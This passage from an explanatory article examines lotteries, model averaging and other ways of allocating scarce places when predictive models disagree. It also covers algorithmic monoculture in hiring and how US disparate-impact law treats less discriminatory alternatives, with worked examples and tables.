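The partial lottery lowered utility by 0 to 1.9 percentage points across the nine combinations of places and qualified patients that the researchers tested. The largest loss came with 500 places and 550 qualified patients, where the lottery selected nine or ten fewer qualified patients. The draw in that case extended to rank 625, so it had to include some unqualified patients.

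The partial lottery's consistency depends almost entirely on its design. With 250 places, 125 patients enter the draw and each has roughly a 50% chance, so about 62 of the 1,000 patients get different results in two draws. That makes the consistency about 0.94, whichever model supplies the scores.

The weighted lottery for everyone came much closer to the variety of equal-utility allocations when 550 patients were qualified. Its consistency was 0.73, against 0.71 for random equal-utility allocations. But utility fell from 0.95 to 0.90, so the lottery selected 13 or 14 fewer qualified patients. Part of the extra variety comes from selecting more unqualified patients. Random allocations with a utility of 0.90 would have a consistency of about 0.69.

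This lottery lost substantial utility because its reference point of 0.75 comes from the share of patients who get places, not from the scores. Far more than 250 patients in this pool have high scores, and their weights are all close to 1, so the lottery barely distinguishes between them. An equal draw among about 540 patients would have the same consistency. Raising v from 2 to 5 changed neither the utility nor the consistency.

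If the scores are accurate, randomising will on average reduce realised utility by as much as it reduces expected utility. Jain and colleagues suggest that it may reduce realised utility little or not at all because so many equal-utility allocations exist, but this doesn't follow, since those allocations are a minute fraction of all the possible ones. The partial lottery loses little utility because it exchanges people with similar scores.

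#### Did the partial lottery beat every search for models?

Jain and colleagues also state that the partial lottery outperformed all four ways of finding models on every fairness measure. Their main results support this in three of four settings, sometimes by only 0.01. The exception is the setting with 250 places and 550 qualified patients, where at least one search method did better on each of the three measures:

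- Models trained on different features reached an illness ratio of 1.10, compared with 1.14 for the lottery. (The researchers treat a lower ratio as less discriminatory, despite the problems described earlier.)
- The same models had a consistency of 0.92, compared with 0.94.
- Weight perturbation spread places more evenly across age groups, with an entropy of 2.33 compared with 2.23.

The paper's additional results show the same pattern when only 10% of patients get places. In all three of those settings, at least one search method beat the partial lottery on each measure.

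The partial lottery also can't select anyone far below the cutoff. With 250 places, that rules out everyone below about rank 312, so at least 43% of the 550 qualified patients would miss out however often the hospital repeated the draw. Only 22% were selected by none of the models trained on different features, although some of the others may have got a place under very few models.

### Basing the draw on uncertainty

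A fixed band around the cutoff treats all scores as equally reliable. Jain, Creel and Wilson tested two alternatives on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. They used data on 78,294 people who had received no assistance, and counted the 44% who stayed unemployed for at least a year as qualified for help.

The first alternative uses disagreement between models. The researchers trained 11 models, each on a random half of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 put in the top k got a place, and a weighted draw filled the rest. A person's weight was the share of the models that put them in the top k. For the case where 25% of people get help, the table compares this method with a draw near the cutoff that has the same number of places and the same number of people.

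| Type of model | Places drawn | Utility of top-k | Utility, draw based on disagreement | Utility, draw near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

The advantage doesn't always hold. When only 10% of people got help, the decision trees disagreed so much that the draw filled 97% of the places. Utility fell from 69.5% to 64.6%, while a draw among people near the cutoff would have lowered it only to 68.3%.

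The second alternative is a lottery for people whose records look unlike those in the training data. The researchers flagged about 20% of people as unusual, then took the places that top-k selection would have given to flagged people and reassigned them by an equal-chance lottery among everyone flagged. This can select people with very low scores, but the lottery covered only 1–3% of the places, so each flagged person had roughly a 1–4% chance. It lowered utility by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 for a lottery of the same size near the cutoff.

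In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) propose the more general rule that each person's chance of a place should equal the probability that they truly belong among the top k. An institution can do this by randomly drawing a possible outcome for each person from its estimates, then selecting the k people with the best drawn outcomes.

The two patients from the last section have a 0.9 and a 0.5 chance of being qualified and compete for one place. If exactly one comes out as qualified, that patient gets the place. Otherwise, a coin toss decides. The first patient's chance of getting the place is then 0.5 plus half the difference between the two scores, or 0.70. Two applicants with scores of 0.702 and 0.699 would have almost equal chances.

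With 320 qualified patients expected among 1,000 and places for 250, the rule gives each patient a chance of about 0.78 times their score, so a patient who scores 0.9 has a 70% chance and one who scores 0.1 has an 8% chance. This is very close to Broome's standard of proportional chances, and every patient with a score above zero has some chance of selection. But if the scores are accurate and the cutoff is near 0.6, the hospital would select at least 15 fewer qualified patients than with top-k selection.

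Singh and colleagues therefore let institutions adopt the rule partially, by guaranteeing each person only a fraction of the chance the full rule would give them. In a test that ranked films by their average ratings, even the full rule lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by less than one percentage point. That measure also gives credit for films lower down the list, so the result doesn't show that the loss would be small when everyone below the cutoff gets nothing.

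The rule also makes people's chances less sensitive to small changes in scores. Devic, Korolova and colleagues (2024) prove in *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions* that a ranking without randomness can't limit this sensitivity unless it ignores the scores. If two sets of scores produce different rankings and one set changes gradually into the other, the ranking must switch at some point, and a tiny change there moves someone by at least one whole rank. Under a version of Singh and colleagues' rule that breaks ties at random, a person's chance of holding any given rank can't change by more than the total change in everyone's predicted probabilities.

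Unequal uncertainty can also exclude whole groups. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) gives the example of 2,000 minority students who each have a 10% chance of being qualified. About 200 of them would be expected to be qualified, yet none would be selected if enough other students had higher scores. The paper proposes a ranking designed to give each group the same results as a fair lottery among the qualified candidates.

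### Research grants

Funding agencies already use partial lotteries. New Zealand's Health Research Council began in 2013 and the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019. Most such funders reject proposals below a quality threshold and give the rest equal chances in a lottery. The Swiss funder instead estimates a range for each proposal's quality. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the funding line, rejects those whose whole range is below it, and draws lots among the others.

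*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) shows that a funder that trusts its probabilities can't gain expected utility from a lottery. A lottery's expected utility is an average over the selections it might produce, so at least one of those selections must do as well as the average, and the funder could choose it directly. Such a funder would need another reason to use a lottery, such as fairness.

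A lottery can protect against the worst case when the funder has no probabilities it can trust. Suppose two proposals compete for one grant and reviewers can't tell which is better. If the funder always chooses the first, it might always fund the worse proposal, whereas a coin toss guarantees a 50% chance of funding the better one. Goldberg and colleagues extend this to many proposals with a method called MERIT, which takes a range of possible quality for each proposal and maximises the expected number of top proposals funded in the worst case those ranges allow. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting one whose whole range is higher.

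Lotteries can also have sharp cutoffs. In the example with 100 places, the person at rank 125 has a 44% chance of selection and the person at rank 126 has none, even if their scores differ by only 0.001. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found the same problem in review data from the Swiss funder and two machine learning conferences. Under existing lottery designs, changing one review by one point could change a candidate's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

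Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes the chance rise in a straight line with the score until it reaches 100%:

chance = w × score + b, with results below 0 counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1.

The slope w determines how much scores matter, and the institution chooses b so that the chances add up to the number of places. For scores of 0.25, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 and two places, a slope of 2 requires b = −0.6 and gives chances of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. If the second score rises to 0.45, b becomes −0.65 and the two middle chances change to 0.25 and 0.75. The lottery gets closer to top-k selection as the slope gets steeper, and to an equal draw as it gets flatter. A hospital that wanted a lottery near its cutoff could use this rule instead of the fixed band that Jain and colleagues tested.

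### Averaging, abstaining and reconciling

Researchers have also proposed combining models so that nobody's result depends on an arbitrary choice between them. In the earlier example with three places, the third place went to X under model A and to Y under model B. Choosing a model at random would give X and Y each a 50% chance of that place. Averaging the two models' scores gives X 0.700 and Y 0.701, so Y always gets it.

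Averaging models' scores can produce a selection that none of the models would make alone. Suppose three people compete for one place. P scores 0.9 under one model and 0.3 under another, R scores 0.3 and 0.9, and Q scores 0.8 under both. Neither model selects Q, but Q has the highest average score. The institution still ends up with one selection, however many models it averages. In the hospital experiment, the people selected this way were older than those in a typical equal-utility allocation.

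Cooper and colleagues proposed *abstention*, which means making no prediction for people about whom the models disagree too much. In the example, the institution would select V and W and set X and Y aside, with one place still to fill. A lottery between X and Y would widen the range of possible selections, while a fixed tie-breaking rule would not. If staff decide, their choices may vary, but Jain, Creel and Wilson don't consider this a substitute for a lottery, because social biases can concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised people. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, published in 2025, describes a method that has no randomness and can return a set of possible answers instead of a single one. An institution with fewer places than candidates in the set would still have to choose among them.

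*Reconciliation* uses past outcomes to correct models that disagree. Suppose that for 100 past patients, one model's scores average 0.70 and another's average 0.50. At least one average must be wrong by 0.10 or more. If 55 of the patients were qualified, the first model's scores were 0.15 too high on average. Lowering its scores for that group by 0.15 reduces its mean squared error there by 0.15², or 0.0225. Repeating this wherever the models differ substantially makes both models more accurate and brings their scores closer together.

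These methods are useful when models disagree because of errors that data can correct. But as Jain and colleagues point out, the methods all start from the scores the models already give. A qualified patient who scores low under every model will also have a low average, and there will be no disagreement to trigger abstention or reconciliation. An institution can still average several models to improve its scores and then use a lottery for the people near the cutoff.

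### Objections to using chance

In a lottery, some people with stronger claims lose their places. In the example with 100 places, the person at rank 76 is certain of a place under top-k selection but has a 44% chance of losing it in the draw. Jain, Creel and Wilson reply that the institution doesn't really know whose claim is stronger, so the loss of utility may not be real. The hospital results mostly support this reply near the cutoff, but the reply is much weaker for the lottery open to everyone, in which 13 or 14 qualified patients lost their places.

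A lottery between two people with equal claims is fair only before the draw, when both have the same chance. Singh and colleagues note that if the two compete repeatedly, coin tosses will give each about half the places, but if they compete once, one gets everything and the other gets nothing. Singh and colleagues still consider a coin toss fairer than an arbitrary rule that always favours the same person.

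Another worry is that a lottery could hide a poor model, because the institution could blame bad results on chance. Singh and colleagues argue that a fair lottery can give institutions a stronger reason to improve their predictions. With the two patients scored 0.9 and 0.5, top-k selection gives the place to a qualified patient 90% of the time, and perfect information would raise this to 95%. Under Singh and colleagues' rule, the figure is 78%, so perfect information would add 17 percentage points instead of five. They leave open whether fair lotteries strengthen this incentive in general.

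A lottery can also help test a model. If chance decides who gets a place near the cutoff, the hospital can compare similar patients who won and lost to see whether the programme helped them. This comparison leaves out patients who were never in the draw. A lottery also wouldn't remove bias from the scores. If a model underrates Black patients, a lottery weighted by its scores will still give them lower chances than equally sick White patients.

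Applicants would also have to trust that the draw was genuine. Singh and colleagues point out that outsiders can check a repeated lottery statistically, but it is much harder to verify that a single decision was random. They suggest that many institutions care more about being able to defend their decisions than about making fair ones. Choosing an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is close to random, but it follows a rule that is easy to explain.

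Despite this, some institutions have used lotteries. Jain, Creel and Wilson mention admissions to schools and medical schools, and the allocation of COVID-19 treatments. They reject lotteries for criminal justice because they think each defendant's case should be judged separately. Wilson told MIT News that everyone with a stake in an allocation should help decide how much randomness to use.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah's 2025 paper cites surveys in which most scientists with doctorates supported some randomness in research grant decisions. This is weak evidence that patients would accept losing a place in a hospital programme by chance, because scientists who apply for grants often know from experience how much reviewers disagree.

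## If many institutions select, do different models spread the chances?

A rejection does less harm if the next institution might judge the person differently. With only one hospital programme, replacing one good selection with another changes who misses out, but not how many. If patients can apply to several, it also matters whether every programme rejects the same people.

Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many institutions rely on the same model or on very similar ones. They fear it will lead to *outcome homogenization*, in which the same people repeatedly get bad outcomes. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gave the first mathematical definition of outcome homogenization and found that outcomes became more homogeneous when models shared more of their training data. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues then reported homogeneous outcomes among systems already in use, in *Ecosystem-level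 analysis of deployed machine learning reveals homogeneous outcomes* (2023).

The *systemic exclusion rate* is the share of people turned down by every institution they apply to. A high rate isn't always a fault. As *Picking on the Same Person* points out, law firms are right to reject everyone who hasn't passed the bar exam. A high rate among qualified people is more worrying.

### Three hospitals

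Suppose three hospitals each have 250 places, and the same 1,000 patients apply to all three. As before, 320 patients are qualified and each hospital selects 219 of them. If the hospitals select the same patients, the same 101 qualified patients are rejected by all three, so the systemic exclusion rate among the qualified is 101/320, or 32%.

If each hospital instead independently draws an equal-utility allocation at random, a qualified patient misses out at all three with probability (101/320)³, or about 3%. On average, about ten qualified patients are then rejected everywhere, instead of 101, although each hospital still selects exactly 219 qualified patients.

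The 3% is only a standard of comparison, and real models fall somewhere in between. In the hospital experiment by Jain and colleagues, the most varied models were those trained on different features, and two of their selections typically differed by about 25 patients each way. A second hospital using such a model would therefore reach at most about 25 patients whom the first had missed, and a third hospital at most another 25. This puts a lower limit on the share of qualified patients who miss out everywhere:

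| Hospitals | Same selection | Models trained on different features | Independent equal-utility selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 32% | at least 24% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | at least 16% | 3% |
| 5 | 32% | at least 10% | 0.3% |

The limit for five hospitals comes from the 10% of qualified patients whom none of these models selected. With the least varied models, more than a quarter of qualified patients would not be selected, no matter how many hospitals there were.

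### Choosing a model at random

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman proposed a remedy in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They argue that one employer doesn't wrong an applicant just by relying on a meaningless pattern in its data, because employers have no general duty to pursue their own aims efficiently. But if many employers rely on the same pattern, the applicant loses a large share of the available opportunities. Creel and Hellman argue that a loss this large needs to be justified, and that a meaningless pattern doesn't justify it.

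Creel and Hellman therefore want to make decisions less uniform instead of removing every arbitrary pattern. They suggest keeping several good models and choosing one at random for each decision. In their example, one model finds every qualified applicant except Juan, and another finds everyone except Alice. If all employers use the second model, none of them shortlists Alice. If three employers each choose between the two models at random, Alice and Juan each have a 7/8 chance of making at least one shortlist.

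Jain and colleagues reply that this helps only if the models select different people. If both models miss a third qualified applicant, choosing between the models at random gives that person no chance, however many employers there are. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models make diversity possible in theory, but that standard training often does not produce it unless developers aim for it.

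Institutions can also vary their selections without varying their models. If three hospitals ran independent partial lotteries using the same scores, a patient with a 50% chance in each draw would have a 7/8 chance of at least one place. Patients ranked too low to enter any draw would still have no chance.

### Would more people end up with a place?

The three-hospital example counts selections, but a patient usually needs only one place. If all three hospitals select the same 250 people, 500 of the 750 places are left over. Offering those places to the next patients on the list would fill them, whether or not the hospitals used the same model.

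Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make this argument about hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed and every job is filled, the same number of people end up without a job whether firms share a model or use different ones. Using different models changes only who those people are. The 32% and 3% therefore describe final outcomes only if institutions leave declined places empty, or if one person can use several places. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a shared model might leave some jobs unfilled, because firms would all compete for the same candidates.

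They also doubt that different models would give everyone a turn. Suppose two firms have one job each. One ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so A and C get the jobs. The next year both firms reverse their rankings, and B is still left out. If both firms used the same ranking, the candidate in last place would miss out, so changing who came last would always change who missed out.

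Spreading the chances isn't always fairer, either. Suppose fairness requires giving the stronger of two candidates a 90% chance of a job and the weaker a 10% chance. A shared model that always picks the stronger candidate comes closer to this than a system of varied models that gives each candidate a 50% chance.

These arguments are convincing against the claim that shared models must leave more people unemployed, but weaker against the claim that shared models harm the people they reject. In Hedden and Raghavan's main setting, firms rank every candidate and go down the list until their jobs are filled. Real applicants may give up or run out of money before a firm reaches them, and long unemployment can itself make them harder to employ.

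#### Learning who was wrongly rejected

Using different models can also affect how good the selected people are. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates whose quality they could estimate only roughly. Firms that made independent estimates hired better people overall than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. Firms that shared the average of all their estimates did slightly better still, though they would again all rank the candidates the same way. The simulation assumes that firms make independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan consider implausible. Using different models helps less when firms have more errors in common.

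The objection they take most seriously is that firms may never discover a shared model's mistakes. An employer doesn't see how a rejected applicant would have performed. If a few early disappointments make a type of candidate look weak, every firm that shares the data may stop hiring such people, and no new evidence will correct the impression.

To test this, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picked the option with the better record so far. The group failed to identify the better option more often when everyone saw the same record than when it was split into several parts with separate records. A shared model could avoid the problem by deliberately trying uncertain candidates, but each firm would rather leave that to others.

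### Evidence from language models and hiring

Mila Gorecki and Moritz Hardt compared the two worries in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*. They tested 50 language models, from small open ones with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the best commercial ones at the time, using four versions of the prompt. Although the models were similar, they rarely all rejected the same person. Gorecki and Hardt conclude that the most realistic outcome lies between a strict monoculture and excessive variation.

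*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real decisions. It covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers screened applicants with software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database, and recommends applicants who score above 0.5. The company reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so different employers' models often score the same results.

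Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were not. If each position had independently turned down 42–50% of applicants, roughly the rates in the study, these figures would have been about 3–6% for four positions and at most 0.1% for ten. Applying to more positions helped, but much less than it would have if the decisions had been independent.

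Bommasani and colleagues also had the company run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each of the 939 applicants with results was recommended by at least 52 models, or 11%.

This agrees with Gorecki and Hardt's finding that complete exclusion is rare. But nobody applies to every position, so people can still be rejected everywhere they apply. If the applicant with 52 recommendations applied to ten positions with different models chosen at random, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none would recommend them. In a more realistic simulation, Bommasani and colleagues limited each person to models that shared applicants with the models that had actually screened them. People needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if decisions were independent.

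The study can't show how many of these rejections were mistakes, because it has no separate measure of who would have done the job well. Even perfect models would all reject anyone unsuited to all the jobs. Jo and colleagues raised the same problem about language models and hard questions.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Applicants were rejected by several employers about as often as they would have been if the employers had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such rejections in their own data may be specific to having one vendor. But Kline, Rose and Walters had designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing, so there were few strong or weak candidates for employers to agree about. The comparison would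 probably look different with real applicants.

Because pymetrics uses a fixed cutoff, more varied models would let more applicants through to a recruiter, but they wouldn't create more jobs. Hedden and Raghavan think passing a first screening is often worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though an interview can provide practice and encouragement.

### When variation protects people and when it harms them

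The opposite worry is that different models make outcomes arbitrary. As Lee, Alvero and colleagues summarise it, a decision is hard to justify if it depends on which of several equally defensible models an institution happens to use, and the individual suffers the consequences. Jain and colleagues, like Creel and Hellman, call a model arbitrary only if it fails to serve the institution's purposes, so they don't accept that an equally defensible model is arbitrary.

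That may not satisfy an applicant whom another good model would have accepted. But if every institution had to use the same model, the result would still depend on which model they chose, and the applicant would have nowhere else to try.

Whether using different models helps depends largely on how many approvals a person needs. Suppose three institutions each wrongly reject 10% of the people they should accept.

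| Share of these people who are wrongly rejected | One shared model | Three models with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| by all three institutions | 10% | 0.1% |
| by at least one institution | 10% | 27% |

The total number of mistakes is the same in both columns. Someone looking for one job or one loan is much better off with different models, because they need only one acceptance. A traveller who has to pass automated security checks at three airports is better off with a shared model, because a mistake at any of them would stop the journey.

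Variation also does harm when one institution is supposed to apply the same rule to everyone. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) argues that disagreement between equally good models makes it hard for a platform to enforce a consistent policy. If nobody can tell correct decisions from mistaken or arbitrary ones, the platform may remove too much or too little without anyone noticing. Unlike a hospital programme, a platform has no fixed number of places to share out. It could allow every acceptable post, so it has no reason to remove some to give others a chance.

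The people who benefit most from variation between models may not be those who need it most. Hedden and Raghavan cite Peng and Garg's model of job markets, in which sending more applications tends to get a candidate a better job if firms use different models, but not if they share one. People with more money can often afford to apply more widely.

Ganesh and colleagues consider controlled variation desirable where homogenization is a bigger concern than arbitrary individual decisions. They cite evidence that people strongly dislike deliberate randomness in automated decisions. Institutions that use different models because they collect different information might meet less resistance, since each could give applicants a reason for its decision. They might also find some of the qualified people who score poorly on the records other institutions use.

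## Does a fairer selection found in hindsight count as a less discriminatory alternative?

A fairer selection found in hindsight probably doesn't count as a less discriminatory alternative by itself. Under US anti-discrimination law, an institution can be liable for not using a different practice that would have served it equally well with less harm to a protected group. A list of people compiled after seeing the outcomes isn't a practice the institution could have followed. The list may still be a good reason to look for a fairer model or a fairer way of filling places.

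### How a disparate impact case works

US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, where an institution treats people differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex, from *disparate impact*, where an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than another. As Laufer and colleagues explain, algorithms are more likely to raise disparate impact claims, because few developers set out to discriminate. A case has three steps:

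1. The person suing shows that the practice affects groups differently. For example, a lender approves 40% of men and 28% of women.
2. The lender can reply that the practice meets a legitimate business need, usually by showing that its model predicts repayment well.
3. The person suing can still win by presenting a *less discriminatory alternative*, which is another practice that would meet the same need with less disparity.

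In employment cases, six federal appeals courts consider whether a disparity is large enough to matter in practice, and three refuse to, according to a survey cited in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024).

Rejected applicants rarely have the data or skill to build a less discriminatory model, so *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that businesses should have to make reasonable efforts to find one. It also warns that accuracy, the usual test of whether two models serve a business equally well, is less reliable than it seems, and that the best alternative may not involve an algorithm.

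### The law after 2025

The federal government has turned against disparate impact claims. In April 2025, the president issued an executive order directing agencies to give them low priority. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing them from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In December, the Justice Department removed them from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. Agencies can revise these rules again, so a lender's or hospital's duties depend on the rules in force when it makes a decision.

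Only the agency that funds a hospital can enforce Title VI's rules on disparate impact against it. For a hospital that takes Medicare payments, that would probably be the Department of Health and Human Services. A separate 2024 federal rule required hospitals, from May 2025, to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that support patient care and use inputs such as race, sex or age. The models that Jain and colleagues trained use age and sex, so the rule would probably have covered a hospital that used them. But a hospital could make reasonable efforts without searching for the least discriminatory model.

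Employment law is harder for an agency to change because Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991. As Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) summarise the test in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, even a practice that an employer can justify is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. Workers can sue even when federal agencies decline to.

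States also have their own laws. Laufer and colleagues list New Jersey's January 2025 guidance on algorithmic discrimination among the statements in which officials tell firms to look for less discriminatory algorithms. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intend it.

### A selection, a model and a rule

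Suppose again that A, B, C, G and H are the women in the ten-person example. Model 1 selects four women and one man. A rejected man could point out that selecting A, C, D, E and H would have included just as many qualified people and one more man. The imbalance therefore wasn't necessary for that level of utility, but this comparison doesn't show how the employer could have known to prefer E to B, or why it should have chosen H, who has one of the lowest scores under both models.

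The table separates this kind of evidence from alternatives an institution could use. The last column is an inference from the wording of the legal test, not a summary of court decisions.

| What the challenger presents | Could the institution use it on new applicants? | Probable role in a case |
|---|---|---|
| A fairer selection compiled from known outcomes | No | Evidence that a better practice might exist |
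| A fairer model | Yes, once it decides how to turn scores into places | A possible alternative, if it also works on new people |
| A fairer rule, such as a model combined with top-k selection or a lottery | Yes | The most complete alternative |

Laufer and colleagues show why good results on existing data aren't enough to establish that a selection rule is a less discriminatory alternative. Courts often can't measure accuracy on recent applicants, because those applicants' outcomes are still unknown, but they can measure the gap in selection rates between groups. A rule could select exactly the past applicants who turned out to be qualified, plus every recent applicant. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, but it would give no sensible way to choose among next year's applicants.

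They therefore propose that an alternative should count only if a court can reasonably *project* that it will be at least as accurate as the original model and have a significantly smaller gap. That judgement depends partly on whether the alternative is much more complex than the original. A large neural network may beat a simple regression on the existing data only because it has memorised that data.

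By this standard, the reference allocation in the hospital experiment wouldn't qualify, because it depends on illness counts from the following year. Any argument that the hospital should have done better has to be based on expected utility, not on the realised utility that makes so many selections look equal.

Hindsight can still help decide what an institution should do next. Suppose a lender finds two equally accurate models, each with an approval gap of eight percentage points, and picks one arbitrarily. A year later, the gap turns out to be ten points for the chosen model and six for the other. Laufer and colleagues argue that the later data are the best basis for deciding which model the lender should use from now on, but a poor basis for blaming it, because it had no way to tell the models apart when it chose. They leave open how a court should reconcile the aims of assigning blame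 and guiding future choices.

### Could every place go to minority candidates?

Jain and colleagues suggest that the missing selections could be much fairer. They write that if at least k′ minority candidates are qualified, there is an equal-utility allocation made up entirely of minority candidates.

That condition isn't enough, because someone also has to fill the other k − k′ places. If A, B, C and D were the only minority candidates in the ten-person example, there would be four qualified minority candidates, as the claim requires, but five places. The claim is correct if there are at least k minority candidates in total and at least k′ of them are qualified. (If fewer than k − k′ of them are unqualified, an all-minority selection would have higher utility than the baseline, which the original definition also allows.)

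The hospital data rarely meet these conditions. In the version that Auerbach and colleagues use, 5,582 of 48,784 patients are Black, or about 114 in every 1,000. They couldn't fill 250 or 500 places, so the claim fails in six of the nine settings that Jain and colleagues tested. With 100 places, it depends on how many Black patients are qualified:

| Illnesses needed to qualify | Qualified patients the baseline selects | Share of Black patients who would have to qualify | Share of all patients who qualify |
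|---|---|---|---|
| at least 3 | 85 | 75% | 19% |
| at least 2 | 93 | 82% | 32% |
| at least 1 | 97 | 85% | 55% |

Black patients in the original data had an average of 1.90 illnesses, so at most 63% could have had three or more, which rules out the top row. In the other two rows, Black patients would have to qualify far more often than the pool as a whole.

A more useful figure is the largest number of minority candidates that an equal-utility allocation can include. If q minority candidates are qualified and u are not, and there are enough other candidates to fill the remaining places, the maximum is

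min(q, k′) + min(u, k − k′).

Suppose 50 of the 114 Black patients are qualified, and the hospital selects 219 qualified patients for 250 places. It can then select at most 50 + 31 = 81 Black patients. To reach that number, it would have to fill all 31 remaining places with Black patients who don't need the programme. This would raise the selection rate for Black patients, but those 31 places would still benefit no one.

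Even where an all-minority selection exists, it would be a strange goal for the law. An institution that chose it because of the candidates' race would commit disparate treatment. Employment law also protects every racial group, so the selection would replace one disparity with another. Auerbach and colleagues therefore count a gap in either direction as unfair.

### How much can a search achieve?

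A firm might argue that its disparity is the unavoidable price of accuracy. Laufer and colleagues calculate when that is true. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of qualified people it selects minus λ times the share of unqualified people it selects, where λ sets the cost of wrongly selecting people. If group 1 has the higher share of qualified people, a rule with no gap in selection rates can match any model whose usefulness is at most

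1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares of each group who are qualified.

Suppose each group has 500 people, with 200 qualified in group 1 and 120 in group 2. A perfect model would select only those 320 people, leaving a gap of 16 percentage points. Also selecting 80 unqualified people from group 2 closes the gap with the smallest loss of usefulness. With λ = 1, usefulness falls from 1 to 1 − 80/680, or about 0.88. The baseline in the hospital-sized example scores only 219/320 − 31/680, or about 0.64, so the firm's argument would fail.

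The theorem lets the number of people selected vary, which a programme with 250 places can't do, but its conclusion holds here too. With hindsight, the hospital could select 125 people from each group and still reach 219 qualified people, 119 from group 1 and 100 from group 2.

#### Changing the least certain predictions

Laufer and colleagues also prove that checking whether any less discriminatory rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But they show that a firm with full information could efficiently find a rule very close to the best one. If the law required an alternative to be better by some minimum amount, computational difficulty would therefore be a weak excuse for failing to find one.

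Dai and colleagues found a fast, exact method for one important case, closing the gap in positive predictions between two groups. Changing a yes-or-no prediction for someone with a probability p of being qualified lowers expected accuracy in proportion to |2p − 1|, which is 0.04 for a person at 0.52 and 0.90 for a person at 0.95. The method therefore changes the least certain predictions in each group and finds the best mix of changes between the groups. This is why closing the gap reduced accuracy so little in the credit and health data.

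This approach has two drawbacks. It uses group membership to change individual decisions, and legal scholars disagree about how far the law permits that. It also changes more decisions in the smaller group, where each change has a larger effect on the group's average. When Dai and colleagues removed the gap between men and women in the credit data, they changed the predictions for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men.

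The method also lets the number of positive predictions vary, whereas a programme with limited places would have to keep it fixed. Swapping selected and unselected people near the cutoff would lower the quality of the selection only slightly, but there may not be enough such swaps to close a large gap.

#### Retraining and choosing the fairest

A firm can avoid using group membership in individual decisions by training many models in the ordinary way and choosing the one with the smallest gap. To test this, Laufer and colleagues trained 10,000 models for each method on each of two datasets. They repeatedly drew 100 models, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of people, and measured its gap and usefulness on another set. The table shows the results for the adult income dataset, compared with the average model.

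| Type of model | How the models varied | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | resampled data | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression | resampled data | −1.7 | −0.019 |
| Random forest | resampled data | −1.0 | +0.012 |
| Random forest | random seed | −0.6 | +0.013 |

The search reliably reduced the gap, and with random forests it also improved usefulness. On the much smaller credit dataset, where the initial gap was tiny, no reduction was statistically significant.

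Firms have complained that such a search could go on forever. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a procedure for showing that a firm has searched enough. A simple calculation suggests that stopping is reasonable. If the gaps of retrained models follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.5 below and the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 below. The last 900 models would cost nine times as much to train as the first 100 and bring a much smaller improvement.

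#### Changing the weights

An institution can also search for a fairer way to combine the attributes it already uses. *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection* (Cai, 2026) gives the example of a college that weights grades and test scores equally. Its 500 highest-scoring applicants include 150 women and 30 Black applicants, but the college wants at least 200 and 50. Cai's method looks for the smallest change in the weights that meets both targets, such as 0.54 for grades and 0.46 for test scores. If no weights within the permitted range meet both targets, the college learns that its original weighting principle conflicts with them.

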